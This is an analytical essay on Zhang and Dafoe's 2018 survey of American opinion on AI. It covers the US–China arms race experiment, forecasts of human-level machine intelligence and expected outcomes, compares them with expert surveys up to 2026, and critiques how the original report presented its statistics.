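Zhang and Dafoe conclude that Americans underestimated both countries, which led the world in AI by most measures. The United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China had 23%. But only one country can be the best in the world, so someone who knew that the United States was first and China second should have rated China "above average", as 45% did. The evidence of underestimation is stronger for the United States, which 31% rated average or below. Underestimating the United States also fits a wider pattern. In a survey that Zhang and Dafoe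 cite, 15% of the public called American scientific achievements the best in the world, compared with 45% of scientists.

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of adults said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% considered the two countries equal and 33% were not sure.

### The arms race experiment

All 2,000 Oxford respondents read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. According to this prompt, the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short additions, written like a news article:

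- **National advantage:** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and to work with American companies, particularly on military systems. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.
- **Danger of a race:** Some prominent thinkers feared that the two countries would rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a possible result. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority between nations the "most likely cause of World War Three".
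- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents appeared here, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking thought AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization", but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

Respondents then rated how far they agreed with two statements, which YouGov showed in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between research laboratories and common safety standards.

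| Text after the prompt | People | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| National advantage | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Danger of a race | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, only the text on the danger of a race had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. None of the three texts clearly changed support for cooperation. Respondents who read the argument for national advantage supported military investment slightly less than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

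### A "slight" effect or 27%

In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe write that the danger text "slightly decreases" support for military investment. This seems to conflict with the full results in the Center's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, where the text lowers agreement by 27%.

A fall of 27 percentage points would have left agreement at about 22%, and a fall of 27% in the share who agreed would have left it at about 36%. The actual figure was 46%. The 27% refers to the average score on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). With "don't know" answers replaced by the overall average, as in the rest of the analysis, the published percentages give an average of about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 among people who read the danger text:

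(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 = 0.27

This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.613 and 3.446, a fall of 5%. The drop of 0.17 points is a better measure. The average would fall by that much if one person in six moved one step toward disagreement, for instance from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", so "slightly" is the fairer description.

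Responses shifted mostly at the ends of the scale. The share answering "strongly agree" fell by 5 points and the share disagreeing rose by 6, while total agreement fell by only 3.

The effect is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 65, but the experiment involved six comparisons (three texts and two statements). The result would not have been significant if Zhang and Dafoe had used a stricter threshold to account for the multiple tests, as they did in the experiment with four terms.

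The common humanity text is another reason for caution. It contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and catastrophic accidents as the danger text, word for word, but its readers supported military investment about as much as the control group did. If the danger text changed minds, Musk's remark must have made the difference. He blamed competition between nations for a future world war, which is a direct argument against racing, while Hawking spoke of AI in general and ended hopefully. The danger text's apparent effect could also be due to chance.

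### What respondents had already read

Every group, including the control group, read a shared prompt that described an arms race as beginning, so the control group's answers may differ from what people would have said unprompted. The prompt could have raised support for investment by making China seem threatening, or support for cooperation by making the race seem dangerous.

Other polls suggest that support for AI weapons can rise sharply when another country is developing them. In a Gallup survey reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing AI weapons, but 53% did if another country was building them. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 Brookings survey as evidence that adversaries' behaviour may affect support for military AI.

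Some of the control group had probably also read the warning, which they were not meant to see. The arms race was one of the 13 AI governance challenges, and its description included the passage on uncontrollable systems and catastrophic accidents in nearly the same words. Of the 2,000 respondents, 766 (38%) rated that challenge. If the questions came in the order printed in the appendix, these people had read the warning before the experiment, whichever group they were in. That would make the warning's effect look smaller than it was. Repeating the analysis on the other 62%, using the public data, could check this.

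### Supporting investment and cooperation together

Support for investing in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race, was almost unrelated to support for working hard to cooperate and avoid the dangers of one. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, on a scale from −1, when one answer always falls as the other rises, to 1, when the two always rise together. If respondents had seen the policies as opposed, most people who agreed with one statement would have disagreed with the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative.

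If answers about military investment and cooperation were unrelated, about 24% of respondents (0.48 × 0.49) would have agreed with both statements. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of people who supported cooperation also supported military investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, which would put the share close to the 48% who supported investment in the whole sample. The 29% may describe a single answer, such as "somewhat agree", which about 27% of all respondents gave on investment.

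The near-zero correlation may mean that many people considered the policies compatible. During the Cold War, the United States built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union, and some people believe that a strong military makes a rival more willing to negotiate. The examples in the cooperation statement are also compatible with competition, since a country can agree on safety standards with China and still spend more on military AI.

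The other reading is that respondents had not considered a trade-off. Zhang favoured this reading in her interview, saying that Americans "don't seem to understand" that there is a trade-off. When the interviewer asked whether it might instead be hopeful thinking, she said the question needed further investigation.

Each statement mentioned a downside, so respondents had some reason to think about trade-offs. But neither statement mentioned the other policy, and respondents didn't have to choose between them. If many people had thought of investment and cooperation as parts of one strategy, the correlation should have been positive. A correlation near zero fits better with people judging each statement separately, though it could also result from some people seeing the policies as complementary and others seeing them as conflicting.

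Acquiescence pushes the correlation upward and could hide a real tendency to see the policies as alternatives. Respondents who guessed would have pushed the correlation toward zero.

Many respondents probably did not weigh the two policies against each other. They did not necessarily misunderstand the issue, because the trade-off depends on what kind of investment and cooperation a person has in mind. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing opinion articles or videos that explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. This would show whether people accept that claim when they hear it. To learn what people already believe, a pollster could ask those who agreed with both statements whether the United States can do both, and which they would choose if it could not.

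Zhang and Dafoe also report that people who read the danger text were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive, since the correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily account for that difference.

### How likely cooperation seemed

Each respondent considered three of five issues and estimated how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on each. In the table, "likely" means a chance above 60% and "unlikely" a chance below 40%. The averages for the middle three issues are calculated from the published answers.

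| Issue | Average likelihood | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe and aligned with human values | 48% | 28% | 32% |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 45% | 25% | 37% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 43% | 23% | 37% |
| Guaranteeing a good living standard for people who lose jobs to automation | 40% | 19% | 44% |
| Preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 40% | 18% | 45% |

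Zhang and Dafoe correctly conclude that Americans saw some potential for cooperation on every issue, but more people considered it unlikely than likely on all five. Between 22% and 26% chose the middle option, a 40–60% chance, and 13% to 16% answered "don't know". An average in the forties therefore reflects considerable uncertainty as well as mild pessimism.

More than 1,100 people rated each issue, so a difference of about 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Value alignment was clearly ahead, while surveillance and living standards were tied for last. Zhang and Dafoe find the result for surveillance unsurprising, given how differently the two governments approach human rights. They do not explain the result for living standards. Supporting people who lose their jobs is mostly a domestic matter, and respondents may have struggled to imagine how the United States and China would cooperate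 on it.

Value alignment may have come first partly because its goal was so broad. Two governments can both endorse "safe" and "trustworthy" AI without giving anything up, but a ban on autonomous weapons would require each to give up a specific capability and trust the other to do the same. "Human values" could also mean different things to the two governments, and the question did not specify whose values the AI should follow.

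"Can cooperate" could also mean either that cooperation is possible or that it will happen, and a person could think a weapons ban possible but very unlikely. The question had no time limit, unlike the questions on AI governance challenges, which covered the next 10 years. Someone thinking of the Trump administration's trade dispute with China in June 2018 might have given a lower estimate than someone thinking of the next half-century.

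## Expectations of high-level machine intelligence

In June 2018, the median respondent to the Oxford survey estimated a 54% chance that machines would outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. AI researchers had answered a similar but stricter question two years earlier, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. More Oxford respondents expected such machines to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (27%).

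### Two definitions

Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. These tasks include asking subtle common-sense questions like those a travel agent would ask. Respondents had to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury.

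The researchers' forecast comes from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Zhang and Dafoe co-authored. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered the survey, 21% of those invited. Under the survey's definition, high-level machine intelligence is achieved when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than ...".

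The researchers' definition is harder to meet in two ways. It requires machines to outperform people at every task, while the Oxford definition allows some exceptions. It also takes cost into account, so a robot that nurses better than the median nurse at ten times the price would count under the Oxford definition but not the researchers'. The mention of a travel agent may also have made the Oxford version seem nearer, since many people in 2018 already booked their holidays through a website.

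### The public's forecasts

Respondents to the Oxford survey estimated the likelihood of high-level machine intelligence in 10, 20 and 50 years, using the same seven bands as for other risks in the survey.

| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all respondents | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Mean, all respondents | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| Middle half of all respondents | 30–70% | 50–88% | 70–97% |
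| Median, computer science or engineering graduates | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Mean, computer science or engineering graduates | 48% | 67% | 69% |

The median forecast for 2028, 54%, is the average that Zhang and Dafoe assigned to the 13% of respondents who answered "don't know". The other respondents chose from bands, and the nearest to 54% have midpoints of 50% and 70%. Their median answer was the 40–60% band. Of all respondents, 39% chose a band above 60% and 27% chose one below 40%, so the public leaned only slightly toward expecting high-level machine intelligence within ten years.

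To compare the public with the researchers, Zhang and Dafoe combined the forecasts as the 2016 survey had done:

1. They treated each person's three answers as points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time.
2. They fitted a gamma distribution to the points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs toward 100%.
3. They averaged everyone's curves, so that the combined probability after t years is F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
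4. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The average forecast crossed a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2026 for the public, 35 years earlier than for the researchers. The public's date is less exact than it looks because respondents gave no forecast for any year before 2028, so the date depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

The researchers' overall forecast of 2061 combines very different estimates. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. The American public's forecast was 64 years earlier than that of the North American group.

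### Why the public's date was so much earlier

Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the different definitions explain the gap, but neither of their reasons is convincing. They consider the gap too large for that, and they report similar results from their July 2017 pilot, which they say used the researchers' definition.

The researchers' forecasts changed with the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of about 70 years between answers to the same two questions in an autumn 2023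 survey of 2,778 researchers.

Zhang and Dafoe quote a definition from the pilot that differs from the researchers'. It described computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being" that complete tasks as successfully as the average person can. That is easier to achieve than either of the other definitions, so the pilot cannot show how the public would have answered the strict version. The pilot's median forecasts were 44% within 10 years, 62% within 20 and 83% within 50, all lower than in the main survey, although an easier definition should have raised them. Perhaps people paid little attention to the definition, or perhaps the pilot's Mechanical Turk workers were more sceptical than the general public.

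An older survey of experts is a better test. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition close to Oxford's but somewhat looser.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
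| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2138 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | American public | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |

Even with a looser definition, the experts' predicted date was 14 to 24 years later than the public's, which suggests that the definition accounts for 11 to 21 years of the 35-year gap. This estimate is rough because it compares two different groups of experts who answered several years apart.

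Zhang and Dafoe also cite a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 and the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. If both groups answered the same question, as the comparison implies, differing definitions do not explain the 22-year gap. However, the non-experts were readers of a news article about AI and may have been unusually enthusiastic.

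A tendency to choose the middle of the answer scale explains less. Someone with no idea might well choose 40–60%, as 20% of respondents did for 2028, but excluding everyone who chose that band only raises the average forecast from 54% to 55%. The tendency also can't explain why 39% of respondents chose a higher band.

The answer scale may still have raised the result. A person who thought the chance was 10% could have chosen the 20–40% band because the lowest answers looked extreme. The average forecast is also very close to the average likelihood respondents gave the survey's 15 global risks (56%), which suggests that many people used the scale in a similar way for every question.

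The higher figures for 2038 and 2068 are inconclusive because each person answered for all three dates together. Anyone who chose a likelihood near the middle of the scale for 2028 had to choose the same or a higher one for the later dates to be consistent, since machines that exist in 2028 will presumably still exist later. In the question on job losses, where each person saw only one time frame, the answers barely differed between 10 and 50 years.

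The question's format should also have made the public's date later. Researchers give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain likelihood. In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers put even odds 34 years away when they were asked the first way and 17 years away when asked the second way. The researchers' published dates average the two formats, while the public answered only in the first.

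The answers of computer science and engineering graduates are the best evidence that many Americans really expected high-level machine intelligence soon. Asked the same question as other respondents, these graduates gave it an average 48% chance of arriving by 2028, only 7 points lower than the others did. The conference researchers had put the chance at 10% within nine years. A technical degree evidently does not make people as cautious as those researchers, although research experience might.

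A real difference in beliefs probably accounts for a decade or two of the gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts, and the researchers' stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence probably accounts for much of the rest. This estimate would be less uncertain if Zhang and Dafoe had given half of their respondents the researchers' definition and let everyone type in a number.

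### Expert forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence shifted only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of their shorter-range forecasts had also been too late. In 2016 they expected that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by 2026, and chatbots could do so by 2023.

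More recent forecasts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no single definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is higher than Oxford's median human, but it excludes physical work.

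The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These later figures are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they have to be multiplied by 0.8 before anyone compares them with the Oxford answers:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%, compared with the 70% that the Oxford respondents gave for 2038.
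- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, compared with the 88% that they gave for 2068.

The calculation combines medians from two questions and is only approximate. Still, the American public in 2018 expected human-level machines much sooner than this expert panel did eight years later.

Other forecasters' estimates are closer to those of the Oxford respondents. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030, among participants in its forecasting survey, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These participants are likely to follow AI closely and may expect faster progress than most experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of forecaster and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. It finds none of the forecasts especially reliable. *Artificial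 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that experts know how AI systems work but have no track record of predicting AGI.

It is now 2026, the public's date, and machines do not yet outperform the median person at almost all paid work, much of which is physical. This does not prove the respondents to the Oxford survey wrong, because they gave only roughly even odds that it would happen by then. Their answers look less naive now than in January 2019, when the best available comparison was a group of researchers whose date was 35 years later. The researchers' date has since moved 14 years earlier.

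On at least one measure, the public now expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. All three groups expected the best model to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed three hours by 8 May. These forecasts cover only software, so the reversal since 2018 may not extend to human-level machines in general.

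### Support and expected outcomes

In the Oxford survey, 31% of respondents supported the development of high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% didn't know. Supporters' lead over opponents is barely larger than chance would explain, and weighting makes it even less certain. Support for developing AI in general was 10 points higher. People who supported one tended to support the other (correlation 0.61).

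As with AI in general, support was higher among people with household incomes above $100,000 (47%, compared with 24% of those below $30,000) and among people with computer science or programming experience (45%, compared with 23% of those without). Support did not reach a majority in any group Zhang and Dafoe examined.

College graduates were more favourable to AI in general, but with other traits held equal, they were no more favourable to high-level machine intelligence than people with a high school education or less. Zhang and Dafoe write that, among people equally supportive of AI in general, having a degree significantly predicts opposition to high-level machine intelligence. But the coefficient in their appendix is −0.11 with a standard error of 0.06, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

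Zhang and Dafoe then asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence "could be developed one day" and to say what overall effect they expected it to have on humanity in the long run.

| Expected effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5.4% |
| On balance good | 21.3% |
| More or less neutral | 21.0% |
| On balance bad | 22.4% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 11.7% |
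| Don't know | 18.3% |

The two bad outcomes add up to 34% and the two good ones to 27%, or 26% using the rounded figures in the report's summary. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the narrow lead in support.

People who expected a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence were much more likely to support developing it (a correlation of 0.69). But more people supported development than expected a good outcome, so at least 15% of supporters did not expect one. At least a fifth of those who expected a bad outcome did not oppose development. Some may have thought the technology was inevitable, or preferred that Americans build it first.

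### Why 12% of people is not a 12% chance

The 2016 researchers gave an outcome as bad as human extinction an average probability of 9%, and 12% of Oxford respondents chose "extremely bad." These figures don't show whether the public was more worried than the researchers, because the 12% is a share of people, each of whom could choose only one outcome, while the researchers divided 100% among all five.

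Suppose 100 researchers each give the worst outcome a 9% chance. The average is 9%, but none of them would choose that outcome as the one they expect. If instead nine were certain of it and 91 ruled it out, the average would still be 9%, but nine would choose it.

If Oxford respondents chose the outcome they thought most likely, those who chose "extremely bad" must have given it at least a 20% chance, because the most likely of five outcomes cannot have less. Those who chose another outcome could have given "extremely bad" anything from zero to 50%. The average probability that members of the public with an opinion gave to "extremely bad" could therefore have been as low as 3% or as high as 57%.

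In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues again found that researchers gave the worst outcome an average probability of 9%, with a median of 5%, and one researcher in ten gave it 25% or more. Probably fewer than one in ten would have chosen it in answer to the Oxford question, because someone can give an outcome 25% and still think another more likely.

Zhang and Dafoe tried to put both groups on a single scale, from −2 for "extremely bad" to 2 for "extremely good". They report an average of −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for the researchers. The public's figure agrees with the published percentages, but the researchers' figure seems much too low. The researchers gave "extremely good" an average of 27% and "extremely bad" 9%, which together contribute

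2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36

For the total to be as low as 0.08, the researchers would have to have rated "on balance bad" 28 percentage points more likely than "on balance good". But their median answers were 10% for "on balance bad" and 25% for "on balance good". Zhang and Dafoe may have divided the total by five, the number of outcomes, since five times 0.08 is 0.40. The researchers were still more hopeful than the public, and the gap was probably wider than reported.

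### The implied risk of 80%

Respondents had rated harmful consequences of AI as one of the two least likely global risks, but Zhang and Dafoe use the respondents' answers to derive an "implied global risk" of 80% if high-level machine intelligence arrives within 10 years.

The derivation starts from a standard rule of probability. Harm from AI can happen with high-level machine intelligence or without it, so

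P(harm) = P(harm if machines arrive) × P(machines arrive) + P(harm if they don't) × P(they don't)

If harm is impossible without the machines, the second half of the sum is zero. The published answers give an average likelihood of about 44% for harm from AI within 10 years (the report's appendix prints 45%), and the forecast for the machines was 54%:

0.44 / 0.54 = 0.81

The result depends heavily on that zero. The table shows what happens if respondents thought less advanced AI could also cause a global disaster.

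| Chance of harm without high-level machines | Implied chance of harm with them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 44% | 44% |

In the last row, the risk is the same whether or not high-level machine intelligence arrives. Respondents had good reason to think that simpler AI could do widespread harm, since the survey counted economic damage, which could include mass unemployment, as harm.

The derivation needs other assumptions too:

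- **People answered consistently across questions.** A total of 573 people rated harm from AI, while everyone forecast high-level machine intelligence. Dividing one average by another does not give the average of what individuals believed. Anyone who rated harm as more likely than the machines also contradicts the assumption that one requires the other, and the public data would show how many did so.
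- **"AI" meant the same thing both times.** Respondents rated the risk before they had read any definition of AI, and made their forecast near the end of the survey.
- **The harm would come quickly.** Both answers concern the same 10 years, so machines that arrived in the ninth year would have only one year to cause a disaster.
- **The percentages were real probabilities.** Many people may simply have chosen an option near the middle of the scale. If everyone had answered 50% to both questions out of uncertainty, the same division would have given an implied risk of 100%.

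The 80% figure is also implausible as a measure of what respondents believed, because when asked directly about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 42% of those with an opinion expected a bad outcome. The comparison is imperfect. The survey's threshold for a global risk was serious harm to a tenth of the world's population, and a technology could cause that much harm and still do more good overall. Because of that threshold, even a reliable figure of 80% would not have been an estimate of the risk of extinction.

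### Women, men and worry about advanced AI

Women were less likely than men to support developing high-level machine intelligence (25% versus 39%). Zhang and Dafoe consider this noteworthy because some writers have claimed that the people who worry about advanced AI are mainly men. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who explains this claimed pattern through evolutionary psychology, and the researcher Kate Crawford, who argues that men are free to worry about distant dangers because they do not face nearer ones, such as biased algorithms.

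The result is evidence against the claim as it applies to the general public. If men were much more worried than women, they would probably be less supportive, but they were more supportive even after Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for income, education, programming experience and other traits.

Women's lower support for high-level machine intelligence seems to come mostly from their lower support for AI in general. Among people with the same general support for AI, the remaining difference between men and women was small and not statistically significant. Because people can oppose advanced AI for many reasons besides fear, the question on expected outcomes would test worry more directly, but Zhang and Dafoe did not publish those answers by gender.

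Pinker's and Crawford's explanations may also fit authors and researchers who publicly debate the dangers of advanced AI. Men could dominate that debate even if women in the population are at least as concerned.

### AI as a threat to humanity in recent surveys

The public is still less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. These figures are weak evidence about fear of extinction, because a person can expect a bad effect without fearing for human survival.

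*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University rated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer was the 40–60% band and the average was 50.5%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the original version of the question in 2023, their median was 5% and their average 16.2%.

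The Harvard figures do not represent American opinion, because people who attend an event on this subject are likely to be more worried than most. The question also included a phrase about AI development going "unimpeded" that was not in the researchers' version. The audience chose from ranges, as the Oxford respondents had, while the researchers wrote in a number. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

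Even researchers' answers about extinction change with the wording. In 2023, a separate group of 661 researchers estimated the probability that humans would cause the same catastrophe by failing to control advanced AI. Their median was 10% and their average 19.4%, both higher than the estimates other researchers gave for AI causing it in any way. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The samples were large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

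The public's answers can vary far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The lowest band on the Oxford scale covers everything below 5%, so someone who put the risk at one in 30 would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in 30 million.
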